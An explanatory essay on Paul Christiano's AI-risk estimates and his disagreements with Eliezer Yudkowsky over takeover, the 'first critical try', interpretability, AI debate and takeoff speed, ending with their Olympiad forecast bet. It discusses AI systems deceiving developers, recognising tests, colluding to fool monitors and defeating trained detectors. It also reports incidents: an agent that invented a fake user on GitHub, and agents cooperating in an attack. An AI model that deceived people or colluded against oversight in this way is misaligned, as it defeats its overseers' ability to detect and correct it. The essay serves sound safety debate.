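Ngo noticed that many of these numbers were similar to Christiano's. Removing the 33% and scaling the rest up to 100% makes them more similar still, because the total for catastrophe becomes 46%, the same as Christiano's. But takeover accounts for 36 of those 46 points, compared with 22 of Christiano's. Ngo identified this as their main difference. He was more sceptical of disasters without a takeover because he thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail.

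The other commenter put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90% and was surprised that Christiano put it at 46%, having thought his number was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter also asked what to call this broader risk, since most of the 46% wasn't "from AI" in Christiano's sense. The commenter had evidently taken a figure for a narrower risk as Christiano's estimate of the overall risk, which is the opposite of The Independent's mistake.

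### Do such numbers carry any information?

Christiano claimed little precision for his figures. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new, and he told readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". One significant figure allows about ten values, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. Taken literally, half a significant figure allows about three, the square root of ten. The 22% would then mean little more than that the probability is nearer 20% than 5% or 80%.

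Ngo went further and suggested that his own numbers resembled Christiano's mostly because explicit probabilities are uninformative in this field. Christiano largely agreed. He thought his figures added little beyond quantifying his basic view that takeover could really happen, that a great deal would happen in the ten years after powerful AI, and that the world was better protected against extinction than against losing control.

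The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue more generally that forecasters have no sound basis for a probability of human extinction through AI. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable theory, as an astronomer can for asteroid impacts. Extinction through AI has no comparable cases and no such theory, so they consider any estimate a guess. They cite a late-2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

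They argue that a good track record on other questions would not settle who is right. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

That calculation applies to disputes over whether a probability is 1% or one in a million. It has less force against Christiano, whose main figures are between 10% and 50%. If a forecaster kept giving a 22% chance to events that happen 5% of the time, a few dozen events would be enough to reveal the error. Their point about comparable cases does apply to him, because there aren't a few dozen cases of civilisations building powerful AI to check his numbers against. He offered those numbers as best guesses, without a model behind them.

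For some decisions a rough guess is enough. In 2019 Christiano used his 10% estimate to ask whether one more person should work on alignment. He supposed that good preparation might halve the loss to 5%, and that one person could contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the value of the future. He called that a good deal. If he had started from 3%, the result would have been about one part in 67,000, and someone who cares about the long-term future might well make the same decision. If he had started from one in a million, it would have been one part in two billion. An estimate with half a significant figure is precise enough to distinguish a risk of a few percent from one in a million, but only if there is some reason to trust its order of magnitude, and the tournament's participants couldn't agree even on that.

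The numbers are less useful for conveying to other people how worried to be. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the opposite reaction. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears a risk that almost nobody would accept from an aeroplane or a drug. But words such as "a real chance" are even easier to misunderstand, and Christiano's table at least shows that mass death makes up less than half of his 46%.

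In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first published it, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. In the essay, they partly address this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That principle about government would hold whether the true risk were 0.1% or 40%.

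Another commenter there pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which requires an estimate of the risk without it. For an asteroid, that estimate simply assumes that nobody deflects it. The estimate is harder for AI because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them, and no clear line separates that work from safety measures. Christiano had met this difficulty in his own thread. The closest he came to such a comparison was 50% without effort and 15% with it, and he said he wasn't sure what "no effort" meant.

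## Where does he agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and where does he break with him?

Christiano and Yudkowsky describe much the same danger, though Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk have been far higher. Both expect AI systems to become far more capable than people and think those systems might take control permanently, and neither trusts governments or companies to prevent it. They disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn, and how much AI can help them, before AI becomes dangerous. Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is far too sure of his answers.

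Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for about 21 years when he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that thinks at least as well as people in every domain, to kill everyone. He called it a poorly organised list of rants and published it because the alternative was publishing nothing. He would accept an AGI that could carry out one world-saving task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without that textbook, he expected developers' first serious mistake to kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again.

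Christiano replied on 19 June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements and ends with an overall judgment of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them, so much of the argument is in the comments. In December 2023, a researcher closer to Yudkowsky's side wrote a critical review of the post for LessWrong's annual review of its best posts. The reviewer traced the dispute to differences over how fast takeoff will be, how promising it is to align AI by improving existing methods step by step, and what standard of argument to accept.

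### What they agree on

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He thought this much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technology, and his April 2023 estimates also ranked takeover as more likely. He thought there was a good chance that a takeover would look like a sudden coup, and complained that people constantly replace this possibility with a duller one that fits their view of the world. He saw very little chance of humanity keeping meaningful control over its future if very capable unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

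Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects a clear warning. Christiano wrote that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, and that experts might not agree on the danger until AI already posed a substantial existential risk every year. Even people who worry about accidents tend to think of less outlandish accidents, which are also less likely to be permanent.

Even if experts agreed, he saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. An agreement not to build dangerous AI would need cooperation between rival countries, which has often failed even when the danger was clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would meet a challenge of this kind, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

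Some readers thought he had drawn too pessimistic a lesson from the pandemic. One pointed out that early responses ranged from highly incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, so a sensible response was possible. Another answered that COVID was an easier test than AI, because governments had dealt with similar diseases before, masks were cheap, and a virus can't plan around countermeasures. The first reader replied that governments could take AI more seriously because it might threaten the existence of states, which COVID never did.

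Christiano also agreed that companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. Failures usually force engineers to fix a technology, but an AI product can work well enough to sell while the deeper problem remains. People therefore have to rely on careful reasoning more than usual. One commenter disagreed with both men, arguing that no one can sell an AI system to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things, so commercial pressure might force companies to solve at least some alignment problems.

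Christiano and Yudkowsky also agreed that nobody had a plan likely to work without major revision. Christiano described the strategy of the time as waiting to see whether alignment was a real problem, then improving the approach by trial and error. He thought that many projects meant to help did not address the main difficulties, because researchers choose problems they can make progress on. Alignment had to be chosen for its importance instead, and nobody had made sure that it was solvable.

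Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on some technical points. He doubted there is any reward signal that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI maximise as hard as it could. He also accepted that training a system to earn a reward doesn't generally give it the goal of earning that reward, and that a capable enough system with almost any goal would do well in training.

### Can researchers learn from failure in time?

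Yudkowsky's argument depends on what he calls the "first critical try". He argues that an unaligned AI system above some level of ability kills everyone. Developers can recover from mistakes with weaker systems, but not with the first system above that level. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that practically all of the real danger comes from having no second try, since people solve very hard problems when they can keep trying.

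Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but accused him of confusing this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers could already judge their progress using small models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they couldn't yet answer, and standards for understanding a model's workings that they couldn't yet meet. But nothing compelled a company to wait for the results, which in his view made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

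His accusation is only partly fair. *AGI Ruin* says outright that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and its argument is about which problems those systems will reveal. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, around half of them will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Researchers might produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on a far more capable system.

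Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the problems it hides don't change the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers have a 60% chance of solving deception and, if they do, a 50% chance of solving everything else. Their overall chance of success is then 30%. Deception hides the later problems only in the 40% of cases where developers have already failed, so hiding them doesn't lower the 30%. This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show that 60% and 50% are reasonable figures, and Yudkowsky would put both far lower.

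A commenter who liked Christiano's post suggested a position between the two. The commenter argued that even perfect use of early experiments might prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and that a failure nobody had imagined could still occur after systems became dangerous. The danger would then depend on how long people had to live alongside such systems before finding a lasting solution. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing alignment to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

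The incidents of 2026 support Christiano on one point. The agent that invented a second user to get its code accepted on GitHub was deceiving a person long before any AI could take over the world, so researchers can study deception early. But some models now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which makes Yudkowsky's last condition harder to meet. No one can yet show that a remedy found on today's models will work on a system that could win a conflict with humanity.

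### Will AI help with alignment before it becomes dangerous?

In Yudkowsky's standard example, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order. It persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory that builds machines that kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower limit on what such a system could do.

Christiano thought this would happen if someone were handed an extraordinarily capable AI by magic, but that in reality less capable systems would come first. By the time an AI could design such machines, other systems would already have killed people in more boring ways or transformed research. He also did not expect AI systems to hide their abilities until then, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, and training removes systems that don't. The December 2023 reviewer objected that a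 system could perform well on tasks where developers have plenty of training examples and fail on purpose where they have few.

The disagreement matters because AI might help to solve alignment. Christiano expected AI systems to improve AI as human researchers do, by having ideas, finding faults in them and suggesting changes. They would do this a little at first, then more. By the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He conceded that this doesn't solve the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, there is no guarantee that AI can. But it does answer the claim that self-improving AI must become deadly before anyone has time to react, because alignment research would speed up along with AI research.

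Whether alignment is solved in time depends heavily on how much AI speeds up alignment research compared with other AI research. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twelve. If AI doubles the pace of both, dangerous AI arrives after five years and the solution after six, which is still too late. If AI triples the pace of alignment research and only doubles the pace of other AI research, the solution arrives after four years, one year before dangerous AI. If those multipliers are reversed, dangerous AI arrives after three years and four months, and the solution after six years.

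Yudkowsky's defenders expect the reverse, because developers can train AI on anything they can measure. They can measure whether a new training method improves a model's score, but they have no comparable score for whether an idea would keep a superintelligence under control. Christiano did not answer this objection in the post, and it is probably the best one to this part of his argument.

Christiano withdrew a related claim, that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it understood most of the world better than people do. A commenter thought this set a very high bar, and Christiano agreed that he had been wrong. He still thought AI might contribute a great deal compared with humans, but that people would have different strengths and could keep adding something.

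In 2022 Christiano expected useful help to come well before serious danger. By November 2026, when he hoped for a solution during the intelligence explosion itself, he expected them to arrive almost together, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had described.

### Does anyone need to save the world in one move?

Yudkowsky thought that within two years of a careful company building an aligned AGI, five other organisations would be able to build one that destroyed the world. He concluded that the careful company would have to use its AGI for a pivotal act, one decisive action that stops everyone else. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he didn't advocate this, and had chosen it to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

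The example is meant to rule out easier proposals. Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to stop a reckless competitor could also kill everyone, so an AI weak enough to be safe whatever its goals couldn't do the job. In his words: "There are no pivotal weak acts." He thought an AI that helped the public reason better about science would be useful, but that some other laboratory would still destroy the world six months later.

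Christiano thought that looking for a single decisive act led to unrealistic stories about the future and bad advice for AI companies. Aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what alignment researchers call "free energy", the opportunities a rogue system would need to grow explosively. If ordinary companies with aligned AI had already fixed insecure computers and taken the easy profits, a rogue system would have little left to exploit.

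He also objected that a company with enough power to destroy every rival's chips could dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond, how hard a secret takeover would be and how toxic such a plan was. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival. Someone who gives humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving therefore can't dismiss the policy merely because it will probably fail.

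A commenter gave three reasons why aligned AI might not use up the free energy:

- People might not trust even an aligned system with some tasks, such as securing their nuclear weapons, while a rogue system would not wait for their trust.
- Some defences would break laws or cross borders. The only protection against self-copying machines might be other self-copying machines, released into the wild, and no government might agree to that.
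- Attack can be easier than defence. A system that wanted to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere would be attempting something quite different from the systems trying to keep it there.

These are good objections to the idea that AI systems will balance one another automatically, but they don't establish that a single company should act alone. The reviewer suggested the term "AI defence system" instead, which leaves open whether the protection would come from one act, many products or a treaty.

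Events up to 2026 have done little to settle the dispute about pivotal acts, because no company has had an aligned AI capable of one. But the two men's practical advice has become more similar. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt, and Yudkowsky told the reviewer that humanity should back off and make people more intelligent before continuing. He did not expect theorists to solve alignment on paper or engineers to solve it by adjusting weak systems. In November 2026 Christiano called for a halt to work on better training algorithms, which, like Yudkowsky's proposal, depends on persuading other people to stop.

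### Is training more like evolution or more like breeding?

Natural selection favoured only what helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Yudkowsky sees this as the only known case in which optimising for one simple thing produced general intelligence, and the humans it produced did not want that thing. But humans kept having as many children as before long after they became intelligent, and their behaviour changed only when technology gave them new options.

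From this he concluded that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a slightly wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every test. A system that moves far beyond its training should therefore stay competent but might stop being aligned.

Christiano considered evolution a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the process. He preferred to compare training with animal breeding. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he thought they would quite likely have both traits at every level of ability found in people today. If the most intelligent of the friendly humans continually ran the programme with care, he still expected it to fail eventually, but perhaps only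 at a level far beyond current human abilities, by which time people might have found something better.

One commenter thought the breeding comparison was even better than Christiano had claimed, because a breeder can see whether a dog is docile, whereas no animal can see its own genetic fitness. Altruistic people also often want to become more altruistic, so humans bred for friendliness might choose to reinforce the trait. The reviewer was less impressed, because people in the breeding programme might learn to fake friendliness. A breeder could also start with humans who are already friendly, but nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

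A commenter in the thread disputed Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knows how to use rewards to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs. The commenter objected that this happens to millions of children. They reliably come to care about people, dogs and good food, and those who love animals still love them after learning that animals are made of cells. The reply was that nobody chose what the children would care about. Human development shows that a learning process can reliably lead to concern for real things, but a developer has the harder task of choosing the thing and making the system care about it. The commenter accepted that this would take a process people could steer.

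The good behaviour that Hubinger saw in the models of 2025 fits both analogies, so it does not settle which is better. If training resembles breeding, models should behave well while they are still within the range that breeding can handle. If it resembles evolution, their goals should also look right for a long time and separate from the intended ones late, when the system has many new options. The two analogies lead to different predictions only for systems much more capable than the ones Hubinger was judging.

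### Is it easier to check research than to do it?

Christiano believes that most research is easier to check than to produce. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding those factors without a calculator may take many attempts. His hope of getting help from AI depends on this difference. If people can recognise good alignment research that they could not have produced, they can use AI systems to produce it without having to trust those systems.

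Yudkowsky denied that this would work where it matters most. People want a more intelligent system because it considers possibilities that they can't, and its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. He imagined showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could inspect every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the device depends on physical laws they have never heard of. He thought that if people could follow every consequence of a plan in advance, the system that made it would be too weak to save them.

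Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and wrote in his reply that in nearly every field "verification is much, much easier than generation". When a commenter asked for examples, he said that an average computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. He also said that it is easier to confirm that general relativity fits the observations than to invent the theory, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one.

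Other readers had counterexamples. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, for eleven years before anyone found the mistake. Programmers rarely prove that their software is correct, because writing down exactly what it should do can take as much work as writing the software. Most importantly, Kempe was not trying to fool anybody, and checking is much harder when someone has deliberately made the flaw as subtle as possible.

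Christiano granted that someone could design a computer chip to look useful without being useful. But he thought it would be much easier to recognise a sound argument that the chip was useless than to design such a chip. This is the reasoning behind his earlier proposal for debate between AI systems.

Yudkowsky expected that having AI systems check one another would fail, because sufficiently intelligent systems could read each other's code and agree to share the gains from deceiving people. Christiano replied that real systems would be too messy for that and would have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do. He also thought developers need not rely on the systems' willingness to compete, since they can keep training until they find one that raises strong objections. The reviewer pointed out that a system might compete honestly for years and then cooperate with the others once,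 when the damage would be permanent.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggested that this one question explains most of his own disagreement with Christiano. He wrote that if he assumed solutions are generally easy to check, most of Christiano's other views would follow. One person replied that this diagnosis was not at all accurate, but didn't expect to be able to explain the disagreement productively.

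Christiano's optimism here is in some tension with his own account of an AI takeover, in which people lose control because they can't tell good results from results that look good. His reply to Yudkowsky lists difficulties that ARC had described, and two concern checking. An AI might tamper with its sensors in a way that people couldn't recognise even after studying its plan for a very long time, and some harmful actions have no visible consequences for years. The two positions are consistent if proofs and experiments are easy to check but the long-run effects of a policy are hard to check. Alignment research involves both. It is fairly easy to test whether a method made a small model more honest, but not whether it will keep a superintelligence honest after people have handed over control.

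In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents cooperated without needing to verify each other's code. That makes it harder to assume that AI systems will keep one another in check by default. But the attack did not test Christiano's proposal, because nobody had trained those agents to find fault with one another.

### Could people read an AI's thoughts?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices", and he doubted that finding out would be enough. Even if researchers discovered that a model was planning to kill people, he argued, they wouldn't know how to build an equally capable model that wasn't, and a competitor might go ahead anyway. Developers might also train the model until their detector found no more bad thoughts, which would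 partly reduce those thoughts and partly teach the model to have ones the detector misses.

Christiano agreed that the problem was hard and that many people were unreasonably optimistic about it. But he described Yudkowsky as "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field" and far too confident for someone relying on general intuition. He also argued that to show interpretability can't help, one has to argue that no future researcher will find a way to make it work, not just find a flaw in one way of using it. Yudkowsky readily assumes that an AI looking for ways to cause trouble will find one, and Christiano thought he should give some of the same credit to human researchers looking for ways to prevent it.

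The point about detectors still holds despite this criticism, since it applies to any detector that developers train against. It doesn't rule out using a detector only as an alarm and never as a training target, although a company would still have to decide what to do when the alarm goes off. ARC was still working on the broader question in 2026 and had not yet reached the level of understanding that Christiano had in mind.

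### How alien will AI minds be?

Yudkowsky expected the thinking inside an AI to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". A language model learns from human words, but words record only the surface of human thought. He thought a system probably couldn't become very capable purely by being trained to imitate those words, unless it developed some other intelligence inside it that worked out what humans would say.

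Christiano thought this plausible but far from obvious. Even if language is a poor record of thought, AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, because they get feedback on each prediction almost immediately. Their scientific knowledge might come from explicit reasoning and experiments that a human scientist would recognise. Because they would also be fast and cheap, they could transform the world before they understood most things better than people do. He gave roughly even odds that AI trained to imitate human thought would still be competitive when AI transformed the world.

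If Christiano is right, the first transformative systems will be easier to supervise. They would reason in steps that people can follow, and their strengths might resemble those of a human expert. Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of a pivotal act to also be an expert manipulator, which would make it pointless to have AI systems debate in front of human judges. Christiano saw no reason to expect skill at persuasion to come first, since developers would train the systems mainly for research and give them tools and colleagues for it. He also thought, very tentatively, that AI would have a larger advantage over people in research than in manipulation, because evolution did not prepare humans for research.

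A commenter on Yudkowsky's side conceded that imitation can produce a capable system, but argued that, taken far enough, it would produce one with its own goals that had worked out how to imitate people. The reply in the thread was that the timing matters. The easiest way to get planning from the language models of 2022 was to have them imitate a person who was planning, so the planning came from the imitation. In the dangerous case, a system that already plans for its own purposes chooses to imitate. Nobody in the thread had a good argument for when the first case would give way to the second.

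Later developments have probably weakened Christiano's position on this question. An agent trained to maximize reward has less reason to keep to human methods. However, the agent on GitHub used a very human trick when it made up a person to support its request. It had evidently learned a good deal from human text about how people persuade one another, which makes it less alien but no safer.

### Christiano's verdict on the list

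In his closing assessment, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and supported them with clear arguments, but also made confident assertions that went well beyond those arguments. He thought Yudkowsky offered little new evidence in the list, and mostly reasoned from first principles or drew controversial conclusions from undisputed facts. Christiano thought someone arguing this way should write the arguments out in full and engage with critics, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could state his opponents' views well enough for them to recognise them as their own.

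Christiano was particularly unwilling to accept intuition as evidence. Two mathematicians with different hunches about a theorem, each formed by years of proving similar ones, settle the matter by looking for a proof. He argued that if the previous 20 years had supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, it should have enabled Yudkowsky to predict events better than other people, and he offered to compare forecasts. When discussing how science works, he recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, a particle they discovered in 2012.

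Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow people to shut it down, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the goal was unworkable. Christiano also rejected this argument, replying that MIRI would probably fail at the large majority of problems that established fields routinely solve. When a group rarely solves even solvable problems, its failure is almost no evidence that a problem is unsolvable. In an invented example, a problem starts with a 50% chance of being solvable. If a group solves 80% of the solvable problems it tries, its failure lowers that chance to about 17%, but if it solves only 5% of them, its failure lowers the chance only to about 49%.

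In the last items on his list, Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's claims that worlds which survive have a written plan decades in advance, and that nobody else had been able to produce a list like Yudkowsky's. Christiano didn't think successful projects have such plans, and a commenter added that the Wright brothers would have failed Yudkowsky's test but still flew. Christiano saw Yudkowsky's list mainly as rhetoric or teaching, and said that ARC had already described at least ten difficulties of similar severity, about half of which Yudkowsky had not covered. But when someone asked what plan Christiano had, he answered that nobody really had one with an acceptably high chance of working.

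In the discussion, one commenter mentioned having privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* that largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people felt unable to disagree with him openly until Christiano did. Another commenter, writing later on the same post, had the impression that most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano wherever the two men differed, and still were.

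The reviewer agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident but thought Christiano had drawn the wrong lesson from it. If engineers overlook something in the design of a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel. A good future is also a narrow target, so the less people understand about AI, the more worried they should be. Christiano's post contains a partial answer, similar to one he gave in 2019: a rocket needs every part to function, whereas people have several separate ways to succeed. Uncertainty is a reason for pessimism when everything must go right, but a reason for optimism when there are several independent chances. These chances are not fully independent, however, and a shortage of time could reduce all of them at once.

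Another commenter made almost the same point in 2022, describing their own position as what Christiano would think if he expected AI sooner. Christiano asked which of his disagreements with Yudkowsky should change in that case. The commenter thought most of them would stand. But they thought that if AI came sooner, Christiano should expect less prepared governments, less advanced alignment research and fewer useful warnings, and should put the chance of catastrophe significantly higher.

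## Whose forecasts about the pace of AI progress have held up better?

Yudkowsky did better on the one forecast for which both men published numbers. He gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Christiano gave it 8%, and two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The two men had looked for a bet because they disagreed on the larger question of whether AI would transform the world over several years or in one sharp jump. The evidence on that question up to late 2026 is mixed. Progress inside the AI companies has sped up gradually, much as Christiano expected, but he also expected the world economy to change first, and it has not.

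### What "slow" means

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

This is extremely fast by ordinary standards. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same words differently. In his scheme, which AI Impacts compares with Christiano's, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom.

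A slow takeoff could also feel abrupt to people living through it. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can replace human workers completely and whose output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
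| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. Yet AI output rises from 11% of human output in year 2 to three times human output in year 5.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because people usually build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. Before anyone has AI that can double the economy in a year, someone should have AI that can make it grow by 50%, and he thought the gap would probably last years. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he said the disagreement was about what happens before powerful AI exists, and he thought weaker systems would already have radically transformed the world by then.

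Oddly, as Christiano himself pointed out, a "slow" takeoff means that AI affects the world more and sooner, because the weaker systems matter. Yudkowsky thought it disingenuous to put it that way.

### The conversations of late 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the pace of AI progress in long text chats in the autumn of 2021, some of which included Ajeya Cotra. Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until a sharp jump. He often brought up AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, which he thought should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano answered that it hadn't particularly surprised him and that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump. He expected steady progress mainly in fields where many people were already spending a lot of money.

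Christiano wasn't certain of a slow takeoff. He gave about a 30% chance to world economic output doubling in one year without first doubling over four years, and 10–20% to the wilder kind of world Yudkowsky described.

Some readers couldn't see why the question mattered. Someone replied in the comments that a jump would leave people less time to learn from weaker systems, and that a single small group could then matter more than any government.

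Christiano and Yudkowsky found it very hard to turn their disagreement into a bet. Yudkowsky named several things he thought more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first, and expected the second only after people had faced the danger from unaligned AI. He was happy to bet on the third, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end of the world was close. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

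### The Olympiad forecast

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022, in the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. In at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest had to be capable of winning a gold medal under the contest's time limits.

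Christiano's probability was 8%. He had started below 4% and raised it after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who had done less research, said "at least 16%". Christiano invited him to revise the figure, since a higher one would have earned Yudkowsky more credit, and treated it as exactly 16% when he didn't. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem of any of the four contests, with a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

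The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing "by end of 2025". In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that both the bet and the market use the more precise wording, which required the AI to be built before the contest.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025). One LessWrong commenter at first doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms. The market later paid out on "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

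### Scoring it

The simplest score compares the probabilities that the two men gave to what actually happened:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. A factor of two is one bit of information, and Christiano had promised in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won, the ratio would have been about 1.1 in Christiano's favour (0.92 ÷ 0.84), or roughly an eighth of a bit.

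Even a one-bit update is probably too large. A commenter argued that people should shift their trust by closer to 5% than 100%, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared forecasts the two men made in a few hours, but readers want to know whose general picture of AI is right.

Yudkowsky also thought the medal was unlikely, and other people made better forecasts than either of them. One commenter put the chance at 30%, based only on a feeling that it would be easier than most people thought. That was 3.75 times Christiano's probability and almost twice Yudkowsky's. The prediction market, which used a slightly different wording of the question, stood at 40% soon after it opened, even after a trader had bet it down from 58%.

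### What the medal shows about takeoff

Christiano had written that if AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by 2.3, so he must have thought a medal more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff than in one that wasn't. He reasoned that a medal would show that progress depended on how much engineering effort people chose to put in, rather than on gradual increases in model size. But he planned a smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the years and still couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is close to what happened in 2025.

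He also warned that the bet tested little more than a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so his argument about crowded fields didn't apply, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

A gold medal is also a noisy measure of AI ability. A former Olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out in the comments that specialised software might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems of 2015 without being good at the creative ones. The choice of problems affected the 2025 result too. According to Epoch AI, the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. The medal therefore did not reflect a leap in ability. It is evidence against Christiano's view of how soon AI would win gold, but hardly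 any evidence against his belief that AI would reach that level gradually.

The steps then came very quickly. AI reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024 and gold a year later. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes an essay in which Patel recalls that the models of 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Someone watching from year to year would have seen intermediate systems at every stage, as Christiano's theory predicts, but would have had about three years to react.

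### Is AI research itself speeding up?

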